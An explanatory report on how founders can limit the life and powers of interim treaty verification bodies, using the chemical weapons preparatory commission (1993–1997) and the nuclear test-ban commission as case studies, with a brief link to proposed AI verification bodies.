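# Sunset clauses, review triggers and mandate limits for interim verification bodies

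## What an interim verification body is, and how its life and powers can be limited

An interim verification body is an institution that states set up to prepare or carry out verification of an agreement until a permanent organisation or a final settlement replaces the body. Verification means using inspections, monitoring or data to find out whether the parties keep the agreement. Some interim bodies build instruments and train inspectors for a treaty that is not yet in force. Others inspect a single country while a dispute with it remains unresolved. The best-known long-lived example is the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation, which began work in 1996 and continues because the treaty has not entered into force.

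Founders who want to keep an interim verification body temporary and its task narrow can use several legal devices: expiry dates, termination tied to an event, tests for renewal, reviews, and limits on tasks, staff or money. The choice now arises for AI because several current proposals would have a body develop inspection and monitoring methods before states have concluded any agreement for it to verify. Its founders would have to decide how long it may last and what it may do without knowing when, or whether, a treaty will come.

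### Why the work starts before a treaty binds anyone

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states, or every state on a list, has ratified it. The test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it. If the signatories waited until then to start building the verification system, the ban would bind them for years before anyone could check compliance. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, the test-ban organisation's own account, gives much the same reason for the interim body, saying that the work is very extensive and must all be operational when the treaty enters into force. The monitoring network alone needs 321 stations and 16 laboratories for analysing radioactive particles and gases, often in remote places.

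Much of the remaining work is paperwork and training. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) required the commission to draft five operational manuals, one for each of four monitoring technologies and one for the data centre. For on-site inspections, the commission had to prepare another manual, an equipment list and a training programme for inspectors, and to obtain and test the equipment. It also had to negotiate draft agreements with the states that would host stations, and to report to the first conference of the treaty's parties on how ready the system was.

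A preparatory commission is an interim body that signatories create to prepare a treaty's permanent organisation. *The third BBNJ Agreement Preparatory Committee* (Cremers, Rochette and Gindt, 2026) describes a recent example, which is preparing for the first conference of the parties to the high seas biodiversity agreement. That agreement entered into force in January 2026. The UN General Assembly set up this commission, and its task is not verification.

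The test-ban signatories also allowed their commission to run the monitoring network provisionally, "as necessary", before anyone formally commissioned it. Engineers can hardly test a global network without running it, so preparing to verify is hard to distinguish from verifying. Founders who want a body to do only one of these have to define the difference in its mandate. The problem is greater when people develop and test verification methods before any agreement obliges anyone to accept them.

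### The devices

Imagine ten states that create a Commission to test monitoring equipment for an agreement they are still negotiating. They could write a fixed expiry date into its founding document:

> The Commission shall cease to exist on 31 December 2030 unless the members decide to extend it.

This is a sunset clause in the ordinary sense. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, defines such a clause by automatic lapse, either on a precise date or after a set period. The 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits was to remain in force for at least twenty years, but Kouroutakis does not count this as a sunset clause because the convention did not expire when the period ended. He traces the popularity of the term "sunset clause" to the United States in the 1970s, when the campaign group Common Cause promoted such clauses after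 the Watergate scandal to make government more accountable.

For interim bodies, "sunset clause" has only its ordinary sense, a clause that brings something to an end. In investment law the term means nearly the opposite. *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* (Letizia, 2022) describes "sunset" or "survival" clauses that continue to protect investments made during a treaty's lifetime after the treaty has ended. Under the Energy Charter Treaty's clause, a state that withdraws must still protect existing energy investments for 20 years. Climate campaigners accuse that treaty of slowing the move away from fossil fuels, and *The Energy Charter Treaty* (Jackson, 2024) points out that withdrawal does not necessarily solve the problem. A search of the legal literature for sunset clauses will turn up a good deal about this kind, which prolongs a treaty's protections.

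Instead of a date, the ten states could choose an event-based end:

> The Commission shall dissolve at the close of the first conference of the parties to the Agreement.

The test-ban commission has a clause much like this one. Kouroutakis calls such provisions "conditional" sunset clauses and warns that they leave the exact end date uncertain. Drafters also have to decide who certifies that the event has happened, and consider whether it might never happen. Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) gives an example of each from UN sanctions. In 1995 the Security Council arranged for certain sanctions to end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords, which left little room to dispute whether the condition had been met. In 1999 it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once they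 handed over Osama bin Laden. His death made that impossible, although later resolutions had also reworked the sanctions.

Conditional renewal adds a test to the decision to extend:

> The members may extend the Commission for two years only if an independent panel finds that at least three of its methods detected violations in field trials.

The condition can also be a stated vote. A performance test may be less rigorous than it looks, because the members who wrote it are often the ones who later decide whether to honour it. Galbraith cites the Council's 2001 sanctions on Liberia, which had a one-year limit and a statement that any extension would take Liberia's compliance into account. She calls this a partial standard for renewal and finds its enforceability unclear in practice. The invented clause includes an independent panel to address that difficulty.

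With a review trigger, a date, an event or a measured threshold obliges the members to re-examine the body:

> The members shall review the Commission's mandate every three years, and within ninety days of any year in which its spending exceeds 20 million euros.

Many treaties provide for a review conference, a periodic meeting at which the parties examine how the treaty is working, and that meeting can serve as the trigger. The parties are only required to conduct the review, so if they disagree about what to do, the body carries on as before. A review can also fail because it has too much to cover. After a world summit in 2005, UN member states called for a review of every mandate more than five years old, and examined the mandates one by one. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) describes that process as "ultimately unmanageable" and acknowledges that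 it did not produce the results its initiators had hoped for.

A mandate limit restricts what the body may do while it exists:

> The Commission may test equipment only at sites that a member has offered, and shall employ no more than forty staff.

Such a limit does not set how long a body lasts, though a limit on money can come close to doing so, because a body with no end date can still run out of funds. The test-ban signatories pay their commission's costs every year, and a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of the request normally loses its vote. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists withholding funds among the informal ways states loosen a commitment they have not formally left.

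Founders can loosen one of these devices if they tighten another. Helfer quotes an older argument by the lawyer Richard Bilder that an agreement with strong limits on its subject matter or duration has less need for other safeguards. On that reasoning, the ten states could give a longer life to a Commission with very limited powers, but would want a short one for a Commission with broad powers to inspect.

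### The default rule, and who can use it

The default rule determines what happens to the body if its members decide nothing. It matters more than any other term in the founding document because inaction is easy and common. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that more than 85 per cent of UN mandates contain no provision for review or termination. A United Nations working group (2025) described "automatic renewal through inertia rather than deliberate decision".

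If the parties do nothing, a body with an expiry date ends on that date, while a body whose mandate ends with a specified event continues until the event occurs. A body with only a review trigger also continues, because a review that reaches no conclusion changes nothing. Where a treaty has no clause on its own ending, general treaty law favors continuation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*, a party cannot withdraw alone unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but the parties can end the treaty at any time if they all consent.

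The voting rule determines who can exploit the default. Suppose the imaginary Commission has an expiry date and can be renewed only by consensus. If nine member states want to keep it and one objects, it closes. If it instead has no expiry date and can be closed only by consensus, a single state can keep it open by objecting, even when the other nine want to close it.

Lower voting thresholds weaken this effect. If a decision needs *q* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. The figures for ten members, all voting, are as follows.

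| Votes needed for a decision | Members who can close the body by refusing renewal (expiry date) | Members who can keep it open by refusing closure (no expiry date) | Number of supporters at which the default settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (consensus) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 7 (two-thirds) | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 6 (simple majority) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column gives the levels of support at which the Commission would close under an expiry date and survive without one. Under simple majority the default only breaks a tie, but under consensus it settles every case unless members are unanimous either way. So people arguing about whether a body should have an expiry date are often, in effect, arguing about which minority will get its way.

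A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can therefore end a measure that has an expiry date by vetoing its renewal, or preserve one that has no expiry date by vetoing its repeal. Galbraith, following the legal scholar David Caron, calls blocking a repeal this way the "reverse veto". She reports that after the first Gulf War the US reverse veto prevented any easing of the Council's sanctions on Iraq.

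A body can seek consensus without giving one objector this much power. Under the test-ban commission's rules, members should seek consensus, but if an issue comes to a vote, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance. This kind of rule moves a body from the top row of the table to the middle one, while still giving the minority a day to negotiate.

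### Two ways to fail

Mandate drift is the growth of an interim body's tasks or lifetime beyond what its founders set, without a new decision to allow it. In a 2025 review, the UN Secretary-General warned that mandates may outlive their original purpose if nobody examines them regularly. The review was part of UN80, a reform programme for the organisation's eightieth anniversary, and its proposals include expiry clauses in new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*.

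The opposite failure is to close the body while states still need it. Trained staff find other jobs and instruments fall out of repair, so if the treaty enters into force a year later, nobody is ready to verify compliance. Critics of the UN80 proposals raised a similar worry about human rights work. In a joint submission that the human rights organisation ISHR (2026) published in February, non-governmental groups argued that the needs of victims, rather than "standardised sunset provisions", should determine how long human rights mandates last.

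The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject soon afterwards (Inter Press Service, *UN80*, 2026). In the text, which Dodds reproduces in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), member states committed to including review clauses and timelines in new mandates, but "mandate retirement clauses" only "as appropriate". This makes review the norm and expiry optional, so by the reasoning above, mandates still continue by default.

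Shortening a body's life lowers the risk of drift but raises the risk of early closure, and the effects begin well before the closing date. Helfer describes the same tradeoff in treaties generally. Easy exit persuades hesitant states to join and lets negotiators agree on deeper commitments, but states that fear their partners will leave have less reason to invest in the arrangement. Most of a verification body's value comes from such investment, and a laboratory has little reason to spend four years developing a sensor for a commission that may close in two.

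Renewal dates also change how a body behaves towards its members. Galbraith observes that holders of a Security Council mandate who want it renewed may pay close attention to the concerns of each permanent member. A state that can refuse to renew an inspection body's mandate can use that power to demand proper accounts or, just as easily, to punish findings it dislikes.

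## The chemical weapons commission, 1993–1997: an end tied to an event that came

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, but its permanent verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), could not start work until the convention entered into force. At the signing ceremony, the signatories therefore adopted the Paris Resolution, which created a preparatory commission in The Hague. They adopted it by consensus, according to the motion of approval put to Dáil Éireann (1994), the lower house of the Irish parliament. The commission had no expiry date and was to end after a particular event. That event came in May 1997, about two years later than the planners had hoped, and the commission closed.

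### What the Paris Resolution set up

The United Nations published the commission's founding text in draft in August 1992, and the commission's later documents cite its paragraphs by the same numbers. Under this text, the commission's two purposes were to prepare for carrying out the convention and to prepare the first conference of the states parties. The commission had to plan the staffing of the future organisation, recruit and train technical personnel, buy and standardise equipment, and draft a first-year budget and a scale of contributions. It also had to write 23 sets of draft agreements, procedures and guidelines for the conference to approve. These included detailed inspection procedures, a list of approved inspection equipment, model agreements for the facilities that inspectors would visit, and a system for classifying confidential data.

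None of these tasks allowed the commission to inspect anyone. Ian Kenyon, its former Executive Secretary, later compared its founding text with that of the test-ban commission. In *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, Kenyon and Sims (2000) noted that a shorter grant of legal powers had been enough for the chemical weapons commission, but that the test-ban commission needed a fuller one because it had operational functions and would probably last longer.

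Under paragraph 17, as restated in the OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997), the commission would exist "until the conclusion of the First Session" of the conference of the states parties. Under paragraph 16, its property and functions would pass to the OPCW at that session. The commission would therefore close when the session ended, regardless of how many of the 23 drafts were still missing.

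### Sixty-five ratifications, then 180 days

The conference had to meet within 30 days of the convention's entry into force, so the rule governing entry into force effectively set the commission's lifetime. The convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no earlier than two years after it had opened for signature. The earliest possible date was therefore 13 January 1995.

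| Step | Earliest schedule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 65th ratification | mid-July 1994 | 31 October 1996 |
| Entry into force | 13 January 1995 | 29 April 1997 |
| First conference opens | by mid-February 1995 | 6 May 1997 |

The early schedule looked doubtful almost from the start. By late September 1993, 150 states had signed and four had ratified, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993). At the session covered by that report, the Russian delegation still assumed a start on 13 January 1995 in its argument about the work programme. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1994) recorded one new ratification, by Norway, on 7 April 1994. A start in January 1995 then required another sixty ratifications within about three months.

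Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the date of entry into force. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) pointed out that neither the United States nor Russia, the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified by then. The US president had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the United States was the 75th state to ratify.

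The delay came to a little over 27 months. A commission that might have lasted just over two years lasted more than four.

### How the commission waited

The commission's planners had allowed for a late start. In the autumn of 1993 they divided the work programme into two phases and the budget into two matching parts. Phase I covered the secretariat's continuing obligations. Phase II covered what the future organisation would need immediately after entry into force. It would begin at a "trigger point", defined as 16 July 1994 or the date of the 65th ratification, whichever came later, and run for the 180 days that the convention provided. The commission reviewed the Part II budget each year but could not use the money until the trigger point.

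The figures below come from the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), and are in millions of Dutch guilders.

| Year | Part I (running the commission) | Part II (getting ready to start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15.7 | none |
| 1994 | 34.4 | held back |
| 1995 | 27.3 | held back |
| 1996 | 24.9 | 30.4, released on 31 October |
| 1997 (to one month after entry into force) | 13.2 | continued from 1996 |

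The running budget fell by more than a quarter between 1994 and 1996, which is some evidence against the usual worry that interim bodies grow while they wait. Once Hungary ratified, the budgeted rate of spending rose from about 2 million guilders a month to more than 7 million. Hungary's ratification also triggered the addition of 106 posts, which raised the secretariat's authorised strength from 123 in Phase I to 229.

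Waiting still cost money. The Part I budgets for 1995, 1996 and 1997 total 65.4 million guilders, more than half of the commission's entire budget under that heading. All of that money was budgeted for the period after planners had first hoped the convention would be in force. The delay itself cost less than the total, because some of the money paid for drafting and equipment testing that the commission would have had to do anyway. The accounts do not separate the two kinds of spending.

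The commission avoided both paying trained inspectors to wait for work and losing them to other employers. It began training its 148 inspector trainees only in January 1997, about two months after the trigger. By April it had bought some 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them. According to the OPCW's first budget, 140 of the posts that the commission approved for the new organisation were for inspectors from this first training group.

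The drawback was a hurried last six months. On 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before entry into force, the secretariat had filled only 175 of its 229 posts. In mid-April, 97 member states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders in contributions to the Part II budget, or 37 per cent of that budget. Kenyon and Sims note that the commission had no legal basis for acting against states that did not pay. They judged that this did little harm over four years, but for a longer-lived body they recommended the test-ban rule, which suspends a debtor's vote. Arrears may matter more when a body receives much of its money in one late instalment, because it has little time to chase payments before it needs to spend the money.

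Hiring also raised a legal problem. The commission had to recruit people whom the OPCW would need on its first day, but the OPCW did not yet exist, so it could not employ anyone. In October 1993 the secretariat reported practical and legal difficulties with this task, and delegations doubted whether they could authorise it to hire staff for another organisation. Any interim body set up to prepare a permanent one is likely to face the same difficulty, and a tight timetable leaves less time to solve it.

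The nearest thing to a fixed time limit was the five-year maximum on the free office building that the Netherlands, as host, offered for the preparatory phase. It offered free furniture on similar terms. If the convention had entered into force a year later, the commission would have continued, but its free accommodation would have run out. The commission outgrew the building anyway, and in January 1997 it sublet more space from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

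### What was unfinished at the handover

The commission held sixteen plenary sessions under nine chairmen, and one of its two working groups set up twenty expert groups. Even so, its final report listed pages of questions on which its members had not agreed. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, found that the commission had settled ten of the 23 required drafts. The commission had also identified 46 issues that nobody had listed in 1993, and the first conference resolved only two of them.

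Several of the gaps concerned the core of verification. Members had not agreed on detailed procedures for inspecting former weapons factories, for investigating alleged use, or for challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another party's territory. The commission owned thousands of pieces of inspection equipment but had no agreed list of approved equipment. Smaller questions were also open, such as how to treat plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin.

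The commission could not agree on draft rules of procedure for the conference or on how to distribute seats for the first election to the OPCW's executive council. The conference opened on 6 May and adopted its rules on 12 May, according to the OPCW report of the session. The first budget was also unsettled. In December 1996 the commission had set aside time to discuss it because several delegations doubted the assumptions behind it.

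More time would probably not have closed these gaps. In October 1993 the Russian delegation complained that it could not get agreement even on the aim of finishing the essential documents before entry into force. The documents it considered most important were formats for declarations, procedures for challenge inspections, the equipment list and model agreements for facilities. Three and a half years later, at least part of each was still on the unresolved list. The chemical weapons commission's founding text, like the test-ban commission's, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. But the chemical weapons commission took every decision by consensus, so one determined objector could keep an issue open.

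In its last months the commission treated silence as consent for some decisions. It provisionally approved the draft headquarters agreement with the Netherlands in December 1996, and the approval became final because nobody objected by 10 January 1997. A working group approved the protocol for transferring the commission's assets in a similar way, with seven days for objections. Under this procedure a state had to object to stop a decision, whereas in an ordinary consensus negotiation it could simply withhold agreement. The commission used the procedure for administrative texts but not for the disputed verification questions.

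The permanent organisation operated without the missing agreements. Parties began submitting declarations in May 1997, and inspectors carried out their first inspections in June. Feakes and Kenyon followed the open issues up to the fifth conference, in 2000. They counted some sub-issues separately and warned against treating the individual numbers as precise.

| Source of the issue | Total | Settled by formal decision of a conference | Settled in practice, without such a decision | Still unresolved in 2000 |
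|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Resolution | 36 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Added by the commission | 46 | 12 | 10 | 24 |

Kenyon and Feakes concluded that inspectors and governments could fairly easily settle some questions that diplomats had discussed for years, once they had real inspections to learn from, and that other questions turned out not to need an answer. Kenyon had run the commission's secretariat and Feakes had worked for the OPCW's, so neither was a detached judge, but the dates of the first inspections support their conclusion. But by their count, the secretariat or the executive council settled 22 matters without the conference, although the parties had reserved these decisions for it. States that insist on a complete rulebook may wait a long time for verification to start, but starting without one leaves more of the rules to officials.

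The commission's legal existence ended in stages. Its functions passed to the OPCW when the first conference closed on 23 May 1997. A liquidator, at first the commission's Executive Secretary, then had to collect debts, pay bills and prepare the final accounts. The conference would then dissolve what remained. The process could be orderly because every contract the commission signed had allowed for the commission's dissolution and, where feasible, for the OPCW to take over the contract if it wished.

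### Did the design make the commission short-lived?

The end clause in paragraph 17 closed the chemical weapons commission in 1997 because ratification by any 65 states was enough to bring the treaty into force. The test-ban commission has almost the same clause but is still at work, because its treaty requires ratification by named states.

No single government could keep the commission alive by refusing to ratify, because 97 of its eventual 162 members could have stayed outside the convention without preventing it from entering into force. If the convention had required the United States to ratify before the 180 days could begin, it could not have entered into force before late October 1997. The delay could have been much longer, because senators might have felt less urgency without a fixed date approaching.

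Even this condition took almost four years to meet. Founders who tie a body's end to an event because they expect that event soon should probably plan for it to take at least twice as long as they expect.

People inside the commission also had little reason to resist its closure. The OPCW, which replaced it, had 373 approved posts to the commission's 229, so many staff could hope to move across. The Executive Secretary was a partial exception. At their first session in February 1993, members agreed that if he came from a developed country, the first head of the OPCW should come from a developing one. They then appointed Kenyon, who was British. An interim body with no successor could not offer most of its staff the same prospect of a job in a larger institution.

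The commission's design kept it small while it waited. The two-part budget held back the most expensive preparations until the convention was certain to enter into force, and the end clause kept the commission from using unfinished drafts as a reason to continue. The two-part budget depended on the 180 days between that certainty and entry into force. Without them, the commission would have had to train inspectors before it knew when they would start, or begin verification without them.

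An expiry date would have worked less well. If the signatories had trusted the early schedule and set the commission to expire at the end of 1995, with a margin of almost a year, its mandate would have run out ten months before the 65th ratification. The members habitually decided everything by consensus, so any one of them could have closed the commission by refusing to renew it.

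## The test-ban bodies: technical work since 1976 and a commission with no end date

The signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty gave their preparatory commission almost the same end clause as the chemical weapons commission had, yet the test-ban commission has now been at work for thirty years. It built on the work of a group of government scientists who had spent the two decades before the treaty designing and testing a way to monitor a test ban.

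### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. To detect distant tests and tell them apart from earthquakes, a government needs records from many seismic stations, most of them in other countries. In the mid-1970s governments still disagreed, on scientific as well as political grounds, about whether anyone could verify a complete test ban. Sweden proposed that experts study the technical side separately. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament negotiating forum in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists.

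Console's *The GSE Story* lists subjects from the group's first mandate, including the timely exchange of data between seismic stations and data centres, and the facilities, procedures and costs of centres that would detect, locate and identify seismic events around the world. The group could describe such a system, but only governments could decide whether it would be good enough to verify a ban. That restriction probably helped the group survive, because a Soviet and an American seismologist could agree on how to transmit a record without either government conceding anything about a treaty.

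For most of its life the group had no end date, but its first mandate was limited. The forum, then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, had to decide whether to extend that mandate, and the Dutch representative urged it to do so in a statement to the Conference. In 1979 the forum gave the group a new mandate. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) lists its March 1986 session as its twenty-first overall and its thirteenth under the new mandate. Its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) lists the August 1991 session as the thirty-second overall and the twenty-fourth under that mandate. The group therefore met eight times under its first mandate and at least twenty-four times, over twelve years, under its second. In effect, the forum gave the experts a trial period before letting them continue indefinitely, and it kept receiving reports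 of their sessions.

The work became steadily more practical. By 1984 the group had drafted a preliminary operations manual for international data centres and instructions for a worldwide trial, both included in its third report to the Conference on Disarmament. That year it held the first of three large technical tests, in which participants mainly exchanged measurements read from their seismic recordings. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves on a large scale.

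The third test came close to being a working monitoring system. *GSETT 3* (1994), written during planning, promised an "operationally realistic" trial on an unprecedented scale. The group briefed the treaty's negotiators on the experiment in March 1994, in the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996). Despite its narrow mandate, the group had gone from describing a network to running one in less than nineteen years.

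When the signatories created the test-ban commission, they told it to take over the work begun under the third test and to arrange an uninterrupted transition to the permanent network. Ola Dahlman of Sweden, who had chaired the group, became the first chairman of the commission's working group on verification. Svein Mykkeltveit, a Norwegian delegate to the earlier group from 1986, served in that working group from 1997 until 2019, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research institute.

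The group is the main precedent for developing verification methods, whether for nuclear tests or for AI, before states have agreed on anything to verify. It also shows a drawback of a narrow mandate. The treaty's network detects seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In 1996 Ringdal judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three lay outside the group's mandate, so the commission had more work left to do on them.

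### The resolution of 19 November 1996

The Geneva negotiations ended without consensus, and Australia took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT)* (2026) reports that the vote on 10 September 1996 was 158 in favour and three against (India, Bhutan and Libya). Ten weeks later the signatories adopted the resolution that created the commission.

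Under paragraph 1 of the resolution, which the CTBTO publishes in full, the commission's purpose is to prepare to carry out the treaty effectively and to prepare the first conference of the treaty's parties. The duties with deadlines are as follows.

| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Hold the first session | Within 60 days of the 50th signature |
| Draw up an initial plan for bringing the network into service | Second plenary session |
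| Present audited accounts to the signatories | Every year |
| Report on whether the verification system is ready | First conference of the parties |
| Submit a final report on the whole mandate | First conference of the parties |
| Transfer property and functions to the permanent organisation | First conference of the parties |
| Cease to exist | End of the first conference of the parties |

The early deadlines concern starting work, while the steps for winding up the commission depend on a conference that cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. The resolution contains no expiry date and no scheduled review of whether the commission is still needed. The annual accounts are the nearest thing to a review, but the signatories only have to accept the figures. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists the body's duration as "Indefinite".

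Paragraph 13 requires the commission to make all necessary preparations for verification to work when the treaty enters into force, 180 days after the last required ratification. The chemical weapons commission left inspector training to a period of the same length, but nobody can build several hundred monitoring stations in six months. The test-ban commission therefore had to build its network early and keep it working until entry into force, however long that took.

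Paragraph 14 allows provisional operation "as necessary" and sets no limit on how long or how fully the commission may run the network. Paragraph 17 refers to an appendix of verification tasks, but the list is only indicative, giving examples of what the commission "might need to undertake". The signatories therefore limited the commission by its purpose rather than by a closed list of tasks. The only firm limit is that the treaty does not allow anyone to demand an on-site inspection before it enters into force, though the commission may prepare for such inspections.

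Closing the commission early would be awkward because the resolution has no procedure for amending the end clause in paragraph 21. Paragraph 6 allows a two-thirds vote, but only on the commission's own decisions. The signatories would presumably need to adopt a new resolution. Failing that, they could cut the budget.

They have preferred consensus anyway, even when it delayed decisions. Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that the first session broke down in three days over which countries would fill the senior posts. The South African chairman found a compromise that Russia and Brazil grudgingly accepted, but Iran's delegation had no instructions to approve it and blocked it. The session ended without a budget, a secretariat or a head. CTBTO's *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) records that the members settled all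 three when the session resumed in March 1997. They appointed Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany as executive secretary for an initial 24 months, but his successor did not take over until 2005.

### Why the first conference has never met

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), these are the states that formally took part in the Conference on Disarmament's 1996 session and appeared on lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule prevents the ban from taking effect without the states most able to build a bomb. It also lets any one of the 44 block entry into force, and hence the commission's closure.

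Such a condition is hard to meet even when almost every state is willing. If each of the 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95^44). At 99 per cent each, it would be only 64 per cent. In practice governments watch one another, so one ratification can bring others, but each government can also end up waiting for the rest.

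The signatories had good reason to expect a long wait. India had already announced that it would not sign, and Bangladesh, which has since ratified, had objected to being on the list of 44. Johnson heard several delegates at the first session ask "what was the hurry?", apparently because many of them thought the treaty unlikely to enter into force soon. Some saw the delay as a chance to save money.

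By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026). The chemical weapons treaty entered into force with little more than a third as many ratifications. But the test-ban treaty lacks nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

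Nine of the required ratifications were also missing in 2011. Indonesia ratified in 2012, reducing the number to eight, and Russia brought it back to nine by revoking its ratification on 2 November 2023. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide to the treaty, explains that Moscow wanted to match the position of the United States, which had declared during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification.

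Russia's decision moved the treaty further from entry into force but had little effect on the commission's work. Membership requires only signature, so Russia kept its seat. It also kept operating its 32 monitoring facilities and sending their data to Vienna, and it completed the last of them at the end of 2023. Such a membership rule helps an interim body survive changes of policy like this one, but it also makes it easier for states to retreat from their commitments.

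Article VIII provides for a review conference, normally ten years after the treaty enters into force. The amendment procedure in Article VII also becomes available only after entry into force. Until then, the treaty provides only for conferences under Article XIV. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet and decide by consensus on measures, consistent with international law, to speed up ratification. They may encourage and coordinate, but have no power under that article to remove a state from the list or to bring the treaty into force without it.

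States have held these conferences every two years since 1999. *Navigating the CTBTO*, Mayhew and Höfter's guide to how the commission works, notes that disputes over procedure have sometimes delayed or prevented decisions. The fourteenth conference met in New York on 26 September 2025, and many delegations praised the treaty's near-universal support, according to Bjertén's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (2025). Only Papua New Guinea had ratified since the previous conference. NTI's chronology lists nine ratifications from 2022 to 2024, by states including Gambia, Tuvalu and Sri Lanka, but none of the nine is among the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Diplomats can therefore report new ratifications at each conference even though the treaty is no closer to entry into force.

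### What the commission has built

By 30 June 2025 the commission had installed 301 of the network's 321 monitoring stations and certified 292 of them as meeting its specifications. Detectors for radioactive noble gases, which can escape from an underground test, were further behind, with 32 of the 40 systems envisaged in the treaty installed and 26 certified. Average data availability in 2024 ranged from 84 per cent for the auxiliary seismic stations to almost 98 per cent for the stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air.

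North Korea has carried out all six declared nuclear tests of this century, and the network detected every one. For the first, in October 2006, the data centre combined 22 detections and narrowed the location to 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, in September 2017, it combined 189 detections and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres. Part of the improvement came from the much larger explosion, but many more certified stations were also operating by then.

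The network's designers wanted it to detect any explosion equal to at least 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Robert Floyd, the commission's current executive secretary, put the threshold at 500 tonnes in a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He added that the network will never be able to detect explosions close to zero yield, which the treaty also bans.

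Inspection is the least tested part of the system. The commission has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, but it has held only three full-scale exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026. It had planned to hold the third in Sri Lanka in 2025, but the host withdrew. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that 250 experts searched the desert there for evidence of a fictional explosion. Exercises held six to twelve years apart give inspectors far less practice than real inspections would.

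The commission's budget rose more slowly than US consumer prices between 2007 and 2025, from about $100 million to an approved $139 million. Mayhew and Höfter describe a tradition of zero real growth, in which members adjust the budget for inflation and expect savings to pay for anything new. The secretariat had 340 staff in July 2025, while the July 2026 factsheet lists nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

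From 1997 to 2025 the commission's budgets totalled the equivalent of $3.1 billion, about 80 per cent of it for verification. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million. Members budgeted roughly three and a half times as much for the rest of the verification work, including running the network, analysing its data and preparing inspections. Founders who estimate an interim body's cost from its construction plan could miss most of that cost if the interim period is long.

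### Has the mandate drifted?

The network's data have uses beyond detecting nuclear tests. A seismic station that detects explosions can also detect the earthquake that sets off a tsunami. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the signatories agreed to share data with warning centres, and the commission has since concluded agreements with national centres in many member states, according to the CTBTO. These centres receive data almost immediately, which helps them issue faster and more accurate alerts. Researchers use other data to study whales, the climate and the timing of monsoon rains.

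The 1996 resolution does not mention disaster warning, but the members approved the data sharing, and paragraph 7 allows the commission to conclude agreements that serve its functions. The sharing is therefore an authorised expansion rather than mandate drift. It probably also adds little to the cost, because the commission built the sensors to detect explosions and needed the continuous flow of data to Vienna anyway.

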